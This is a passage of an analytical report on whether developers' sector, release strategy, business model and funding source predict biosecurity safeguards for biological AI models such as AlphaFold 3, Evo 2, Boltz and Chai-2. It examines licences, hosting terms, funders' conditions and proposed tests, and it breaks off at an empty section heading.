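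Some developers say that caution comes first. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of capability without suitable mitigations. King added that no model had reached that level, so DeepMind has not yet had to keep this promise. AlphaMissense is better evidence of caution because DeepMind withheld something after a review.

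AlphaFold 3 is evidence that caution doesn't usually determine whether developers restrict access to their models. DeepMind judged the model safe, restricted it anyway, and then relaxed the restriction after scientists complained. The field as a whole also shows little sign of caution, since the riskier tools in RAND's assessment were no harder to get than the others.

The best evidence that release strategy affects safeguards comes from developers that offer one model in two ways. DeepMind blocked viral sequences on its AlphaFold server but cannot enforce that block on downloaded copies, and Biohub filters its hosted platform while publishing ESMC's weights. Differences in caution between developers cannot explain these differences in safeguards, because each developer had one view of its model's risk. But both developers had already assessed the risk and wanted some protection, so these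 cases do not show that hosting a model would lead an unconcerned developer to add a filter. The API-only models without documented safeguards suggest that it often would not.

One way to separate the two accounts is to find out when a team made each decision. Caution determined the release if the team changed its plans after a risk assessment, but not if its emails or meeting notes show that it decided to publish the weights when it wrote its grant application, two years before anyone considered misuse. Published papers rarely contain this information, but an interviewer could ask for it.

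Releases that outsiders force on a developer would also be informative, because the form of release then changes for reasons unrelated to the team's view of the risk. This happens when a journal insists on weights or a new owner decides to publish them. A cautious team should try to replace the filter it is about to lose, for example by retraining the model without dangerous data, while a team that had safeguards only because it hosted the model will probably let them lapse. AlphaFold 3 comes close to this test. DeepMind partly replaced what it lost by checking applicants and marking each copy, but those measures also protected its business, so they are not clear evidence of caution.

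An experiment would be more convincing. A funder could offer free hosting to a randomly chosen half of a group of academic teams and leave the rest to publish as they normally would. The hosting would have to include basic filters that teams could choose whether to turn on. If many hosted teams turned them on, including teams that had never assessed their models, hosting would be worth paying for. If only the teams that were already worried did so, the funder would do better to spend the money on biosecurity advice before teams make their release decisions.

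## Testing business model as a predictor

A company that plans to sell access to a model will host it whether or not anyone there has thought about misuse. The business model might therefore determine the release strategy, which limits the choice of safeguards. The business model could also affect safeguards directly if customers ask for precautions or object to them.

A company can have several business models. Boltz, for example, gives away structure-prediction models, sells hosted design tools and trains private models for Pfizer. An analyst should therefore record a business model for each release rather than each company, based on what the developer expects someone to pay for.

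### What a safeguard costs and earns

For a company that sells hosted design tools, the main drawback of a safeguard is that it annoys customers. A filter that flags viral proteins will sometimes stop a vaccine developer, and somebody then has to review the request. The company doesn't have to invent the filter, since NTI has developed a method for screening what users submit to protein design tools. But Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, consider filters badly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do. They propose three tiers of customer checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

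Customer identity checks add little work for a firm that negotiates a contract with each drug company, since it learns who the customer is anyway. If a firm lets anyone sign up in a browser, however, it will lose some users with every extra question.

Drug companies also want secrecy, which can conflict with monitoring. Benchling sells software for managing laboratory research and offers Boltz's models to its customers. Under Benchling's *Third-Party Model Terms* (2026), Boltz may process a customer's inputs only to produce the outputs, and must delete both within 30 days. Boltz may keep usage statistics, such as how often a customer calls the model, but these may not include anything derived from the customer's inputs. Read literally, these terms largely prevent Boltz from searching past requests for signs of misuse.

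Secrecy does not have to rule out monitoring, though. In the *AI Service Terms* for its own AI products, Benchling promises not to train models on customers' data without permission but reserves the right to review inputs and outputs to enforce its terms and keep the platform safe. Other sellers can reserve the same right.

Contracts also reduce a seller's liability. Boltz's API terms (2026) require customers to cover the company's losses from claims over their use of the outputs, and cap its liability to each customer at the previous 12 months' fees. These terms protect Boltz well when the customer is a company like Pfizer, but they would not protect it much after an attack, because the victims never signed the contract and the attacker is unlikely to cover Boltz's losses. The seller still has a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, but the risk may seem too remote to justify spending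 money on prevention now.

A company that develops its own medicines, as Isomorphic Labs does, has little use for a filter, because only its own scientists use the model and some of them may need to study viruses. It gains more from protecting the model against theft, which it would do anyway. A partner may want a private copy trained on the partner's data, and the company may then see less of how the model is used.

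A company that gives a model away to attract customers wants as many people as possible to use it. Restrictions on access defeat that purpose. Leaving out viral data interferes with it much less, at least if the company hopes to win customers who work on cancer rather than infectious disease. The usual open-source licences disclaim liability, but the company's name stays on the model, so a scandal could still hurt the company.

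NVIDIA has a different interest because it sells the chips that run the models. A drug designer loses its advantage if a rival can download its model, but NVIDIA earns money when the rival buys chips to run it, so open models such as Evo 2, which NVIDIA helped build, suit its business. A safeguard that shuts out users would cost NVIDIA some sales, while leaving out viral data, as the Evo 2 team did, costs it almost nothing.

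Cloud providers can also profit from closed models. EvolutionaryScale's *Terms of Use* included separate commercial terms for customers who used its models through Amazon's cloud, so Amazon could earn money from a model whose weights customers never received.

Developers who earn nothing from a model don't have to worry that safeguards will put off customers, but they also lack sales revenue to pay for reviewing requests. Their reputation matters mainly to other scientists and to their own funders.

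A company that sells access to a model it hosts can check its users, but it has a commercial reason to keep the checks light. Given these mixed incentives, the companies' own documents are a better guide to what they do in practice.

### Profluent gives away a product and keeps the models

Profluent, a California company, uses language models to design proteins. On 22 April 2024 it released OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor that its models designed. The editor consists of a protein that cuts DNA and a guide RNA that directs the protein to the right place. According to Profluent (2024), the protein differs by hundreds of mutations from any known natural one but can replace Cas9, the standard editing protein, in many experiments.

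Profluent's OpenCRISPR-1, often called an open release, is a protein sequence rather than a model. Anyone who downloads it gets one gene editor and cannot use it to design another. *Introducing OpenCRISPR*, a post in an investment firm's publication, Air Street Press, describes the language models behind the editor as proprietary. Recording OpenCRISPR-1 as an open-weights model would therefore be a mistake.

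Releasing OpenCRISPR-1 makes commercial sense for Profluent. The company charges nothing for it, even for commercial use, but asks users to report when their products reach the clinic or the market, and invites anyone who needs a customised editor to become a partner. It has also filed for patents. In July 2025, Profluent reported that tens of thousands of researchers had accessed the sequence, and promoted its custom gene editors in the same announcement. The company also opened its CRISPR-Cas Atlas, a collection of data on gene-editing systems, which gives outsiders more than a single product because a skilled team could train a model on such data.

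Profluent requires companies that want to use OpenCRISPR-1 in commercial treatments to sign a licence that limits them to ethical purposes. Profluent said the main reason for this requirement was to ensure safe and ethical use. Freethink's *New AI generates CRISPR proteins unlike any seen in nature* reported that the licence prohibits some applications, including editing the human germline, which makes changes that a person's descendants would inherit.

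The prohibition addresses a real ethical problem but does little for biosecurity. Profluent published the sequence in a preprint, so anyone can copy it without signing anything. A patent and a licence help against a company that wants to sell a treatment openly, since Profluent can find it and sue, but they would help little against someone working in secret. The release page does not describe a pre-release risk assessment, though Profluent may have done one.

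OpenCRISPR-1 also provides little evidence of how Profluent releases models. Profluent has since released ProGen3, a family of protein language models. A user who downloads a model can generate new proteins with it, which OpenCRISPR-1's licence was not written to cover, so ProGen3 and any later models need their own entries, based on their own licences, papers and model cards.

### Boltz, from university project to company

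Ouyang explains in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that Boltz began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where researchers wanted an equivalent of AlphaFold 3 that companies could use too. HANSEN, a web service that combines several structure-prediction tools, lists the code and weights of both Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 under the MIT licence.

By shutting out drug companies, Google DeepMind's commercial restrictions created demand for open competitors, which anyone can run without the AlphaFold server's block on viral sequences. DeepMind probably did not intend this effect on biosecurity. The open competitors may not matter much if DeepMind was right that AlphaFold 3 added little risk, but the same sequence of events would be a serious problem with a more dangerous model.

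Boltz launched as a company in January 2026 with investor funding and a platform called Boltz Lab. *Building AI Foundation Models for Molecular Design*, a page from a16z, one of its investors, describes Boltz as a public benefit company that sells infrastructure and does not develop medicines. The platform combines Boltz's open models with proprietary design software, an easier interface and computing power, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Boltz and Pfizer Announce Strategic Collaboration*. Customers pay for convenience and the proprietary software, so Boltz can keep giving away the models that made it popular.

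LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API* (2026) reported that Boltz added an API and separate design systems for small molecules and proteins on 16 June 2026. The new systems' licences may differ from Boltz-2's, so an analyst should check them.

The API terms give Boltz much of what it would need for managed access. Customers must register, supply accurate information and use a personal key. They may not hide their identity when requesting access, and Boltz can suspend anyone who breaks the terms or poses a security risk to the service or its other users. The terms also bar anyone on any of several US sanctions lists, including the State Department's nonproliferation list, which covers people and organisations sanctioned over the spread of weapons.

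Boltz's terms do not mention pathogens, toxins or biological weapons. A customer who tried to make a weapon would violate the general ban on illegal use, so Boltz could act if it found out. The terms are much more specific about competition. For example, customers may not use the outputs to develop AI models that compete with Boltz.

It is also unclear how well Boltz will know its users. The main API terms allow customers to build the models into products for their own users, and make the customers responsible for what those users do. Boltz might then know the company selling the product but not the scientists using it. However, the supplemental terms that Boltz (2026) published on the same day limit customers to internal use and override conflicting agreements. They also refer to general terms of service for the platform, which could contain rules on biological misuse that the API documents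 lack. The API terms also cannot establish that Boltz doesn't screen requests, because a contract need not mention a filter.

### Chai Discovery and Latent Labs restrict their newer models

Chai Discovery released Chai-1, another structure-prediction model, in September 2024. The company offers free use through a website, even for drug discovery, and released the weights and code under the Apache 2.0 licence (*Introducing Chai-1*, 2024). It reported that Chai-1 scored 77% on a standard test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

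The company's acceptable use policy, dated four days earlier, refers instead to a community licence that bans commercial use and drug discovery (Chai Discovery, 2024). Chai may have quickly changed its mind, or it may have edited the announcement after a later change of licence, as EvolutionaryScale did with its page on ESMC. Apache 2.0 does not restrict how the model is used, so the policy probably does not bind people who downloaded the model under that licence.

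Chai's policy bans malicious and illegal use and attempts to get around safety filters, but it does not describe any filters or mention biological weapons. It is far more specific about competitors, who may not use Chai's models to train any AI model with more than 10,000 parameters, which is tiny by modern standards.

Chai's second model had more commercial value. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, Chai Discovery Team (2025) used Chai-2 to design antibodies against 52 target proteins and tested at most 20 designs of each type per target. At least one design worked for 26 of the targets. About 16% of all the antibody designs worked, while earlier methods had rarely exceeded 0.1%.

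This time Chai announced early access to the model for select partners only. Medvolt's *Chai-2 Redefines Antibody Discovery*, a blog post from another company, reported that this access came under a Responsible Deployment Framework that favoured low-risk uses that benefit health. The technical report's main text does not discuss misuse, so an analyst should get the framework from Chai and find out whether the company has ever refused anyone access because of it.

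Chai Discovery's later deals set access on commercial terms. In June 2026 Pfizer got early access to Chai-3 and a custom model trained on Pfizer's data, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Chai Discovery Enters License Agreement with Pfizer* (2026). Small companies in a programme run by the drug maker Eli Lilly could try Chai's protein design tools free, but needed a licence from Chai Discovery before taking a design into further preclinical testing. This requirement takes effect when a design starts to look valuable, which is not necessarily when it becomes dangerous.

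Latent Labs also became more selective about access. In July 2025 it launched its first model, Latent-X, on a website with a free tier for companies and academics. It planned to license models to others and charge for advanced features, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Latent Labs Launches Web-Based AI Tool for Custom Protein Generation*. Five months later it introduced Latent-X2, which designs antibodies. Latent Labs Team (2025) reported success against nine of 18 targets in *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2*, and told readers to apply for access.

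Latent Labs' press release for Latent-X2 includes a question about safe use, so the company probably expected customers or journalists to ask. It answered that it takes part in biosecurity discussions with governments, continually assesses its technology and restricts access in line with EU and UK sanctions lists. It did not describe the assessments. Obeying sanctions is a legal duty, and checking the lists will miss a dangerous person whom no government has identified. But the company has to know a customer's name to check it against a list, and could ask about the purpose of the work at the same time.

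### Comparing developers that chose the same form of release

Business model can appear to predict safeguards even if it affects only the form of release. Suppose that, of 100 developers who sell access to a model, 80 host it and 20 publish its weights, while of 100 developers who sell nothing, 20 host their model and 80 publish its weights. Suppose also that in both groups, 20% of hosted models and 5% of open ones have safeguards. Then 17 of the sellers' models would have safeguards, compared with eight of the others. Sellers would have safeguards about twice as often, although a seller and a non-seller who chose the same form of release would be equally likely to have them.

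A fair test therefore compares developers that have different business models but use the same form of release. The table groups some releases this way.

| Release | How the developer expected to earn money | Documented measures against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | | |
| Evo 2 | Nothing from the model | Excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes; tested for dangerous output |
| ESM3-open | Paid access to larger models | Excluded viral data and some other dangerous proteins; keyword filter |
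| **Open weights and a hosted service** | | |
| Biohub's ESMFold2 | Nothing from the model | Risk assessment; filters on the hosted service; ban on weapons research |
| Boltz's models | Hosted tools and custom models | Registration, sanctions limits and power to suspend users, in the API terms |
| **Hosted or partner access only** | | |
| AlphaFold 3 at launch | Medicines, through a sister company | Risk assessment; block on some viral sequences |
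| Latent-X2 | Licences and partnerships | Sanctions limits; assessments that the company does not describe |
| Chai-2 | Licences and partnerships | Deployment framework, as Medvolt reported |

Evo 2 and ESM3-open have similar safeguards despite their developers' different business models. AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 also have similar safeguards, although AlphaFold 3 came from a company with a drug business to protect and ESMFold2 came from a charity.

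EvolutionaryScale and Boltz show that companies with similar business models can document different safeguards. Both were public benefit companies that gave away some models and charged for a hosted service. EvolutionaryScale reported removing dangerous data from ESM3-open, and nothing similar appears in the Boltz documents described above. This difference is provisional, because companies normally describe their training data in papers rather than contracts. EvolutionaryScale also had more reason for caution, because ESM3 can generate new proteins, whereas Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 mainly predict structures.

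Latent-X2 and Chai-2 are more closely matched. Both models design antibodies, and both companies sell to the drug industry and chose their first users. If business model determined safeguards, the two should have similar safeguards, and on the public evidence they roughly do. Both companies control access and have made general statements about responsibility. This is only weak support for business model as a predictor, because their release strategies also match and could also explain the similarity.

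Biohub and Boltz make a better test because both publish weights and host their models. Biohub earns nothing from its models, but it has documented much more about safeguards than Boltz. It bans weapons research and forbids users to probe its safeguards for any purpose that could enable misuse. If commercial reputation were the main reason for safeguards, one would expect Boltz to have documented more. But Biohub has plenty of money and inherited a team that had already done risk work, so the difference may have little to do with whether each developer earns money from its models.

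### One model on two hosted services

Some businesses host models developed by others. Tamarind Bio sells access to more than 300 molecular design tools and began offering ESMFold2 on the day Biohub released it. Both services offer the same model, so its abilities cannot explain any difference in their safeguards.

Biohub filters requests on its own platform. *ESMFold2 and ESM-C*, Tamarind Bio's announcement of its service, covers the models' accuracy, speed and ways of using them, but not safeguards. Tamarind may still have some, since a launch announcement wouldn't necessarily mention them. If it doesn't, a user whom Biohub turns away could run the models through Tamarind without installing any software.

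Competition between hosts could also weaken existing filters. A company that alone controls a model can impose a check that irritates customers, because they cannot get the model elsewhere. When many companies host the same open model, each risks losing legitimate customers to whichever host checks least. A company that sells hosted access to a private model should therefore lose fewer customers by adding safeguards than one that sells hosted access to an open model. On this reasoning, the effect of the business model on safeguards depends on the release strategy.

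### Whether business model adds anything

The evidence so far suggests that business model affects safeguards mainly through companies' decisions about what to release. Chai and Latent Labs each offered an early model widely, then limited a more valuable one to chosen partners. Profluent gave away one gene editor and kept the models that designed it. In each case the company restricted what it expected customers to pay for. The newer models were also more capable, so safety may have contributed to the restrictions, but the terms described above follow commercial value more closely than danger.

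Broad categories of business model predict only weakly whether a company will release a model's weights. Boltz and Latent Labs both sell design tools to drug companies, yet Boltz publishes the weights of its best-known models and Latent Labs offers only hosted access. The prediction improves if the analyst asks whether the company sells a particular model or uses it to promote what it sells. This risks circular reasoning, because any model a company gives away will look like promotion afterwards. To avoid that, the analyst should classify the model from what the company told investors and customers before the release.

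Teran reports that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites or APIs, and counts these services as new examples of managed access because customers can use a model without getting its weights. The services do limit access in this way, but the contracts described here rarely make clear whether the companies also look at what their customers are designing.

Comparing the hosts of ESMFold2 would directly test whether business model has an effect of its own. With the hosts' permission, a researcher could submit the same short list of controlled sequences to Biohub, Tamarind and any other service that runs the model, and record which requests each one refused. If paid hosts consistently refused more or fewer requests than free ones, release strategy could not explain the difference, because they all host the same open model.

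## Testing funding source as a predictor

A funder often gets involved before a team has chosen its training data, when leaving out dangerous sequences is still easy. It can also ask a university and a start-up for the same safeguards. Funding source might therefore predict safeguards better than sector does.

### Conditions, payments and selection

A funder can set conditions, such as requiring a risk assessment before release. It can pay for safety work, such as an outside evaluation or a biosecurity specialist's salary. It can also choose developers who were already careful, which would make its projects look safer than average even if the money changed nothing about them. Only the conditions and payments are ways for the funding itself to affect safety.

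Comparing funded and rejected applicants can overstate a funder's effect if the funded teams were already more likely to use safeguards. Suppose a funder backs 20 of 100 applicants, and ten of the 20 (50%) later release a model with safeguards, compared with eight of the 80 it rejected (10%). If nine of the 20 and eight of the 80 had also put safeguards on their previous models, the rate rose from 45% to 50% among funded teams and stayed at 10% among the others. The funding then probably accounts for only about one of the ten funded teams that released a model with safeguards.

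Documents and timing can help an analyst separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Signs in the documents | Signs in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A term in the call for proposals or the contract | The safeguard appears in the funded project but not in the team's other work |
| Payment for safety work | A budget line, a named post or an outside evaluation | The work starts with the grant and may stop when it ends |
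| Selection | The funder considered the team's past safety work | The team had safeguards before it applied |

The best comparison would be between applicants the funder narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar. Funders rarely publish the names of rejected applicants, but they could make this comparison themselves.

Selection can also have the same effect as a grant condition. If a funder announces that it favours careful teams, some applicants will add a safeguard to win the grant.

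### Government grants

US federal rules on dangerous biology mostly do not cover AI models. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) denies federal funding to research that makes biological agents more dangerous, but it generally exempts computer-based work. It applies once a team proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent it designed by computer. Under this policy, a group could use a federal grant to train a model on pathogen genomes and then publish the weights.

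The White House will instead convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance.

The policy nevertheless shows that a funding condition can extend to privately funded work, because an institution that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous results can lose eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them may hurt a later application. A federal funding condition on models would therefore bind most American research universities but could miss many start-ups. Funding source would then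 predict safeguards partly because it overlaps with sector.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has paid for model development more directly. Its *Ideas Lab* (2024), a call for proposals on protein design, offered up to $40 million to universities, nonprofits and companies. NSF told reviewers to consider, among other things, how much a project would help the US bioeconomy and whether it had the right mix of partners. The call's own criteria and award conditions do not mention misuse, but NSF's general grant rules also apply and may cover biosecurity. The call favoured uses outside medicine, such as industrial enzymes, many of which probably pose little danger.

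NSF awarded nearly $32 million to five teams under this call. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *NSF Announces Nearly $32 Million Investment to Accelerate AI-Driven Approaches*, list the company Arzeda among the recipients. Companies and academics funded under the call faced the same published terms, so those terms could not explain a difference in their safeguards.

A newer NSF programme could mislead anyone who searches grant documents for the word "safeguard". NSF's *Postdoctoral Research Fellowships in Biology (PRFB)* offers $16.5 million for work on AI and biology to "Strengthen and Safeguard Biotechnology Innovations". The programme description does not explain what fellows should safeguard, or against whom. It lists publication as a measure of success, to ensure that results spread widely.

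Government sponsors can be much more direct. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that built a detailed model of how epidemics would affect the American population. The government sponsor told the group to restrict access, and the group believed the decision would have been much harder without that instruction. The laboratory now runs scenarios for federal agencies and briefs them on the results, but has few options for publishing its work. The model simulates epidemics and does not design or analyse molecules, so it is not a biological AI model in the usual sense, but it is still a clear example of a funder's instruction leading to a safeguard.

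The UK Government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list work on the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons among the successes of the national biosecurity strategy. This describes the government's own work, not a requirement for grant holders.

### Philanthropic grants to the Institute for Protein Design

A grant can count as biosecurity funding without requiring any safeguards. In November 2017 Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $11.4 million over five years for the Institute for Protein Design. Its grant page, *University of Washington — Universal Flu Vaccine*, says the money was meant to support work on a flu vaccine that would work against every strain and to improve the Rosetta protein design software. Open Philanthropy counted the grant partly as biosecurity because the vaccine could protect people in a pandemic. The page does not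 mention misuse of the software or any condition on its release.

Open Philanthropy made two more grants in 2021. One provided $3.2 million for more work on flu vaccines, according to its *University of Washington — Universal Influenza Vaccines (Neil King)*. The other provided $3.3 million for protein design research under David Baker, which Open Philanthropy hoped would lead to better diagnostics and antiviral drugs. The page for Baker's grant mentions no biosecurity element.

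These pages are public summaries, so the grant agreements may contain terms they leave out. The 2017 grant also came well before RFdiffusion, when the misuse of protein design software was a more remote worry. But Open Philanthropy had some idea of where the work was heading, since it thought the experiments might produce enough data for deep learning.

Coefficient Giving has invited academics, nonprofits and companies to propose biosecurity projects, but it did not publish safeguard terms for these protein design grants. Knowing the funder may therefore not be enough to tell what a particular grant requires.

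Other funding may favour openness. In September 2026 the Fund for Science and Technology (2026) announced AI BioDesign, a collaboration between the University of Washington, the Allen Institute and Fred Hutch Cancer Center, with Baker as its lead scientific director. The team will produce open models, datasets and tools. GeekWire put the project's value at nearly $95 million. It is unclear whether the fund required openness or selected a project that the scientists had proposed as open, in which case the funding did not cause the openness.

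### CEPI's terms for AI tools

CEPI asks much more of applicants. In February 2026, it issued a risk form for projects that develop AI tools, including biological AI models, language models and agents (CEPI, 2026).

Applicants score how much their tool would help an expert cause harm, how far it would lower the barrier for a novice, and how independently it would act. They also weigh the benefits against the risks and describe their plans for filtering data, testing the tool and controlling access. Anyone who plans a fully open release must justify it, although scientists more often have to justify withholding something.

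CEPI may require managed access or an outside evaluation, pay for work needed to reduce a risk, or reject a proposal it considers unacceptable. Because it uses these measures together, a comparison with other funders' projects won't show whether conditions, payments or selection explain any unusually good safeguards in CEPI's projects. CEPI's records could help, but applicants describe existing and proposed safeguards in the same box. Separate boxes would show which safeguards predated the funding.

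The form is a template, and CEPI can use all or part of it, so a particular grant may have weaker terms. Applicants, who want the funding, also provide the scores, although CEPI's biosecurity and technical teams review them.

CEPI and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio have signed the Bio Funders Compact. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* warns that many other funders do no rigorous biosecurity review. Even a funder that does one may overlook AI models. The example review in NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) covers proposals that involve or could generate highly transmissible and virulent agents, so a funder could follow it without reviewing a model that only produces designs.

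Some funders have focused on DNA orders instead. In 2024, the US National Institutes of Health announced requirements for buying synthetic DNA, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). NTI reported that participants at a funders' forum later discussed adding DNA screening requirements to future grant agreements. Like the protein designers' promise about DNA orders, these requirements don't add safeguards to the models.

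### Arc Institute's donors and NVIDIA's computers

Arc Institute's founding donors, including its co-founder Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, gave their money before Evo 2 existed. Donors who help start an institute can set general rules for it, but they are less likely to set terms for a model that nobody has yet proposed. The donations may still have helped the Evo 2 team take precautions by paying for the time to filter the data and test the model.

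NVIDIA was closer to the project because it supplied the computers. Arc's promise to share its models through NVIDIA's BioNeMo software favoured wide access and had no evident connection to the decision to exclude viruses.

A company that supplies computing time could ask for safeguards. It knows roughly when training will begin, and a developer cannot easily find another 2,048 chips at short notice, so a request to see the list of excluded sequences before the training run would be hard to refuse. Carter and Butchello's proposal would use computing in a similar way, by offering developers cheap hosting if they agree to managed access.

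### Venture capital

Investors and start-ups rarely publish their agreements, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an investor asked for a safeguard. EvolutionaryScale's seed investors had some reason to want viral data left out of ESM3-open, since a scandal could have lowered the company's value, but no public evidence shows that they asked for this.

Boltz also has venture investors, but the public documents described earlier mention no comparable filtering, so venture funding alone does not seem to predict this safeguard. An interviewer could ask each company whether any investor raised biosecurity before signing, and whether the company changed its plans as a result.

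### One model with several funders

The bacteriophage study of August 2026 had philanthropic, government and university funders, including Arc, NSF and a Stanford institute. It also relied on an earlier model that the team had trained on NVIDIA's computers.

The precautions cannot be attributed to any single funder. The exclusion of viruses that infect eukaryotes came from the earlier model, so NSF's support for the later study cannot have caused it. The choice of a harmless bacteriophage was made in the later study, but its list of funders does not show whether any of them asked for it. An analyst who credits every funder counts one safeguard three times. Crediting only the largest funder is often impossible, because funding statements usually give names and grant numbers but seldom amounts or conditions.

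The Institute for Protein Design also has other funders. The Washington Research Foundation gave it $7 million for work on enzymes and other proteins, according to Indian Pharma Post's *$7 million grant to UW Institute for protein design* (2026). The Open Molecular Software Foundation announced an OpenFold fellowship for students and postdoctoral researchers in Baker's laboratory to speed up work on open-source AI tools. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to Baker covered years when the institute was developing RFdiffusion, but this overlap does not show that the grant paid for the model or influenced its release.

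An analyst should record each funder's terms and which part of the work those terms covered. The strictest term may matter more than the largest grant. If one of five funders requires managed access, the developer has to manage access to the whole model, because it cannot restrict only part of the weights. If another funder requires open weights, the developer must negotiate or turn down one of the grants.

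### Sentinel Bio's role in the evidence

Sentinel Bio has paid for work that measures safeguards and for some of the guidance on adopting them. It funded the dataset that Villalobos and Atanasov described in 2025, commissioned Epoch AI's 2026 survey and supported Carter and Butchello's managed access framework. It also works with CEPI on safeguards for CEPI's pandemic platform. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) lists Sentinel Bio among the organisations promoting the protein designers' 2024 commitments.

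Some of the same people are involved too. Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio contributed to the managed access project, and Sarah Carter, the framework's first author, is a biosecurity consultant at CEPI.

None of this shows that the findings are biased. Sentinel Bio presumably wants more developers to adopt safeguards, and a low count helps make that case. But Epoch AI published its methods and lets researchers request the safeguard data, so outsiders can check the count. A developer whose safeguard the survey missed could also point to its own paper. Carter and Butchello state that they alone wrote their report, although many experts gave advice.

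Because the survey and the framework share funding, they are not fully independent, and their authors may share assumptions about what counts as a safeguard or which precautions matter most. A separate team paid by another funder could recheck a few hundred of the survey's papers to test whether the count depends on those assumptions.

Funding source is also a limited predictor because a funder can influence developers it does not fund. For example, a developer might read the framework and adopt managed access without receiving a grant from Sentinel Bio. The philanthropy's money would have contributed to the safeguard, but the developer's funding statement would not mention Sentinel Bio.

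### Whether to record the type of funder or its terms

The type of funder looks like a weak predictor of biosecurity safeguards. One government sponsor ordered a laboratory to restrict its model, while another, NSF, set no misuse criteria of its own in its protein design call. CEPI does not fit the usual types because both governments and foundations fund it.

Explicit funding terms are more promising predictors, but the evidence for them is thin. The national laboratory's account is one case, and it concerns an unusual model. CEPI issued its form only in February 2026 and has not published figures on how many projects added safeguards as a result. A term also predicts only what it requires, so requiring a risk assessment will not necessarily produce a safeguard.

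Epoch AI's table of models has no column for funders, so nobody can calculate safeguard rates by funding source from it. A researcher with access to the safeguard data could read the funding statements for the 17 models with safeguards that are not frontier LLMs, do the same for a larger group of similar models without safeguards, and ask the funders for their funding terms. The researcher should also ask when each team decided on its precautions, in case the funders chose teams that were already careful.

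Predicting safeguards from explicit funding terms would probably miss most of the developers that now have them. Few funders are known to have terms for biological AI models, and the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out dangerous data without any known requirement from a funder. A written term is a good reason to expect a safeguard, but the lack of one is weak evidence about whether a developer will adopt a safeguard voluntarily.

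## Comparing the predictors on the same set of releases

This report has so far illustrated each predictor with different examples, so all of them can easily look useful. An analyst who codes one set of releases for sector, release strategy, business model and funding source can test every predictor against the same safeguards.

### The selection rule

The choice of releases can decide the result. Safeguards are so rare that someone who starts with the developers known for having them, and adds a few others for contrast, will mostly rediscover what the famous cases have in common. An analyst should therefore write down the selection rule before looking at safeguards, and the rule should not mention them. The comparison below uses this one:

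1. Start with the developers of biological AI models that Teran names in the spring 2026 scan for NTI or in its predecessor, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, which drew on 21 experts. Add Chai Discovery and Latent Labs, because the scans mention companies that sell access to design tools but name hardly any.
2. Take the biological AI models described above that these developers first offered to outsiders, in the form listed, since September 2024. Leave out private models, language models, agents and designed molecules such as OpenCRISPR-1.
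3. Give a family of models a second row only if its developer or its form of release changed.
4. Add four control cases, chosen by type: a government laboratory's model, a large Chinese company's model and two ordinary research models.

The rule reduces cherry-picking, but the test is not blind, because anyone who has followed these developers already knows what it will show for some of them. The rule also leaves out some of their models, such as Profluent's ProGen3. ESM3 and the AlphaFold 3 server were released a few months too early to be included, so they can serve as a check on the results.

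### The control cases

GenomeOcean, the government model, generates and analyses microbial DNA. Zhong Wang of the Joint Genome Institute (JGI), a US Department of Energy facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led the project, according to JGI's *GenomeOcean Leverages AI to Decode Nature's Secret Language*. The department paid for the software. "Government" is a reasonable but imperfect label, because the first author works at Northwestern University, and the copyright notice in Berkeley Lab's *genomeocean* (2025) names both Northwestern and the University of California.

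Zhou, Riley and colleagues noted in *GenomeOcean* (2025) that the first version's training data contained numerous viral species, and hoped other researchers would explore them. JGI's model card for the next version, *GenomeOcean-4B-v1.2*, released in June 2026, lists about 2.7 million added genomes from uncultivated viruses, along with collections of bacteriophages and RNA viruses. The Evo 2 team had removed viruses that infect eukaryotes from similar data. Many of the viruses in GenomeOcean probably infect only microbes, so the additions may be harmless, but anyone can download the weights, and the card mentions neither a safeguard nor a risk review.

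The Chinese company model is BioMap's xTrimoPGLM, which analyses proteins and generates new ones. *A Comprehensive Review of Transformer-based language models for Protein Sequence Analysis* (2025) reports that it has 100 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as Evo 2. Its release date, access terms and safeguards are uncertain. Such gaps are common, and Ruiz Serra and colleagues could not determine how accessible the weights or training code were for almost half of the 383 models they examined.

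The first research model is Trion-1, which combines language with protein sequences and structures. *Trion-1* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as the project leader's affiliations. Tsinghua is a reasonable source for an ordinary academic model, since Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that only MIT had contributed to more biological AI models. Trion-1's safeguards are uncertain too.

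The second research model analyses gene activity in single cells. Its paper, *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), includes a checklist question on whether it describes safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. The authors answered "N/A", explaining that their model does not design biological sequences and that they saw no substantial risk. Under Epoch AI's rules, this explanation counts as a justification, so the model has neither a safeguard nor a risk assessment. The answer still seems reasonable, so a "none" in the table is not necessarily a criticism.

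### The coded releases

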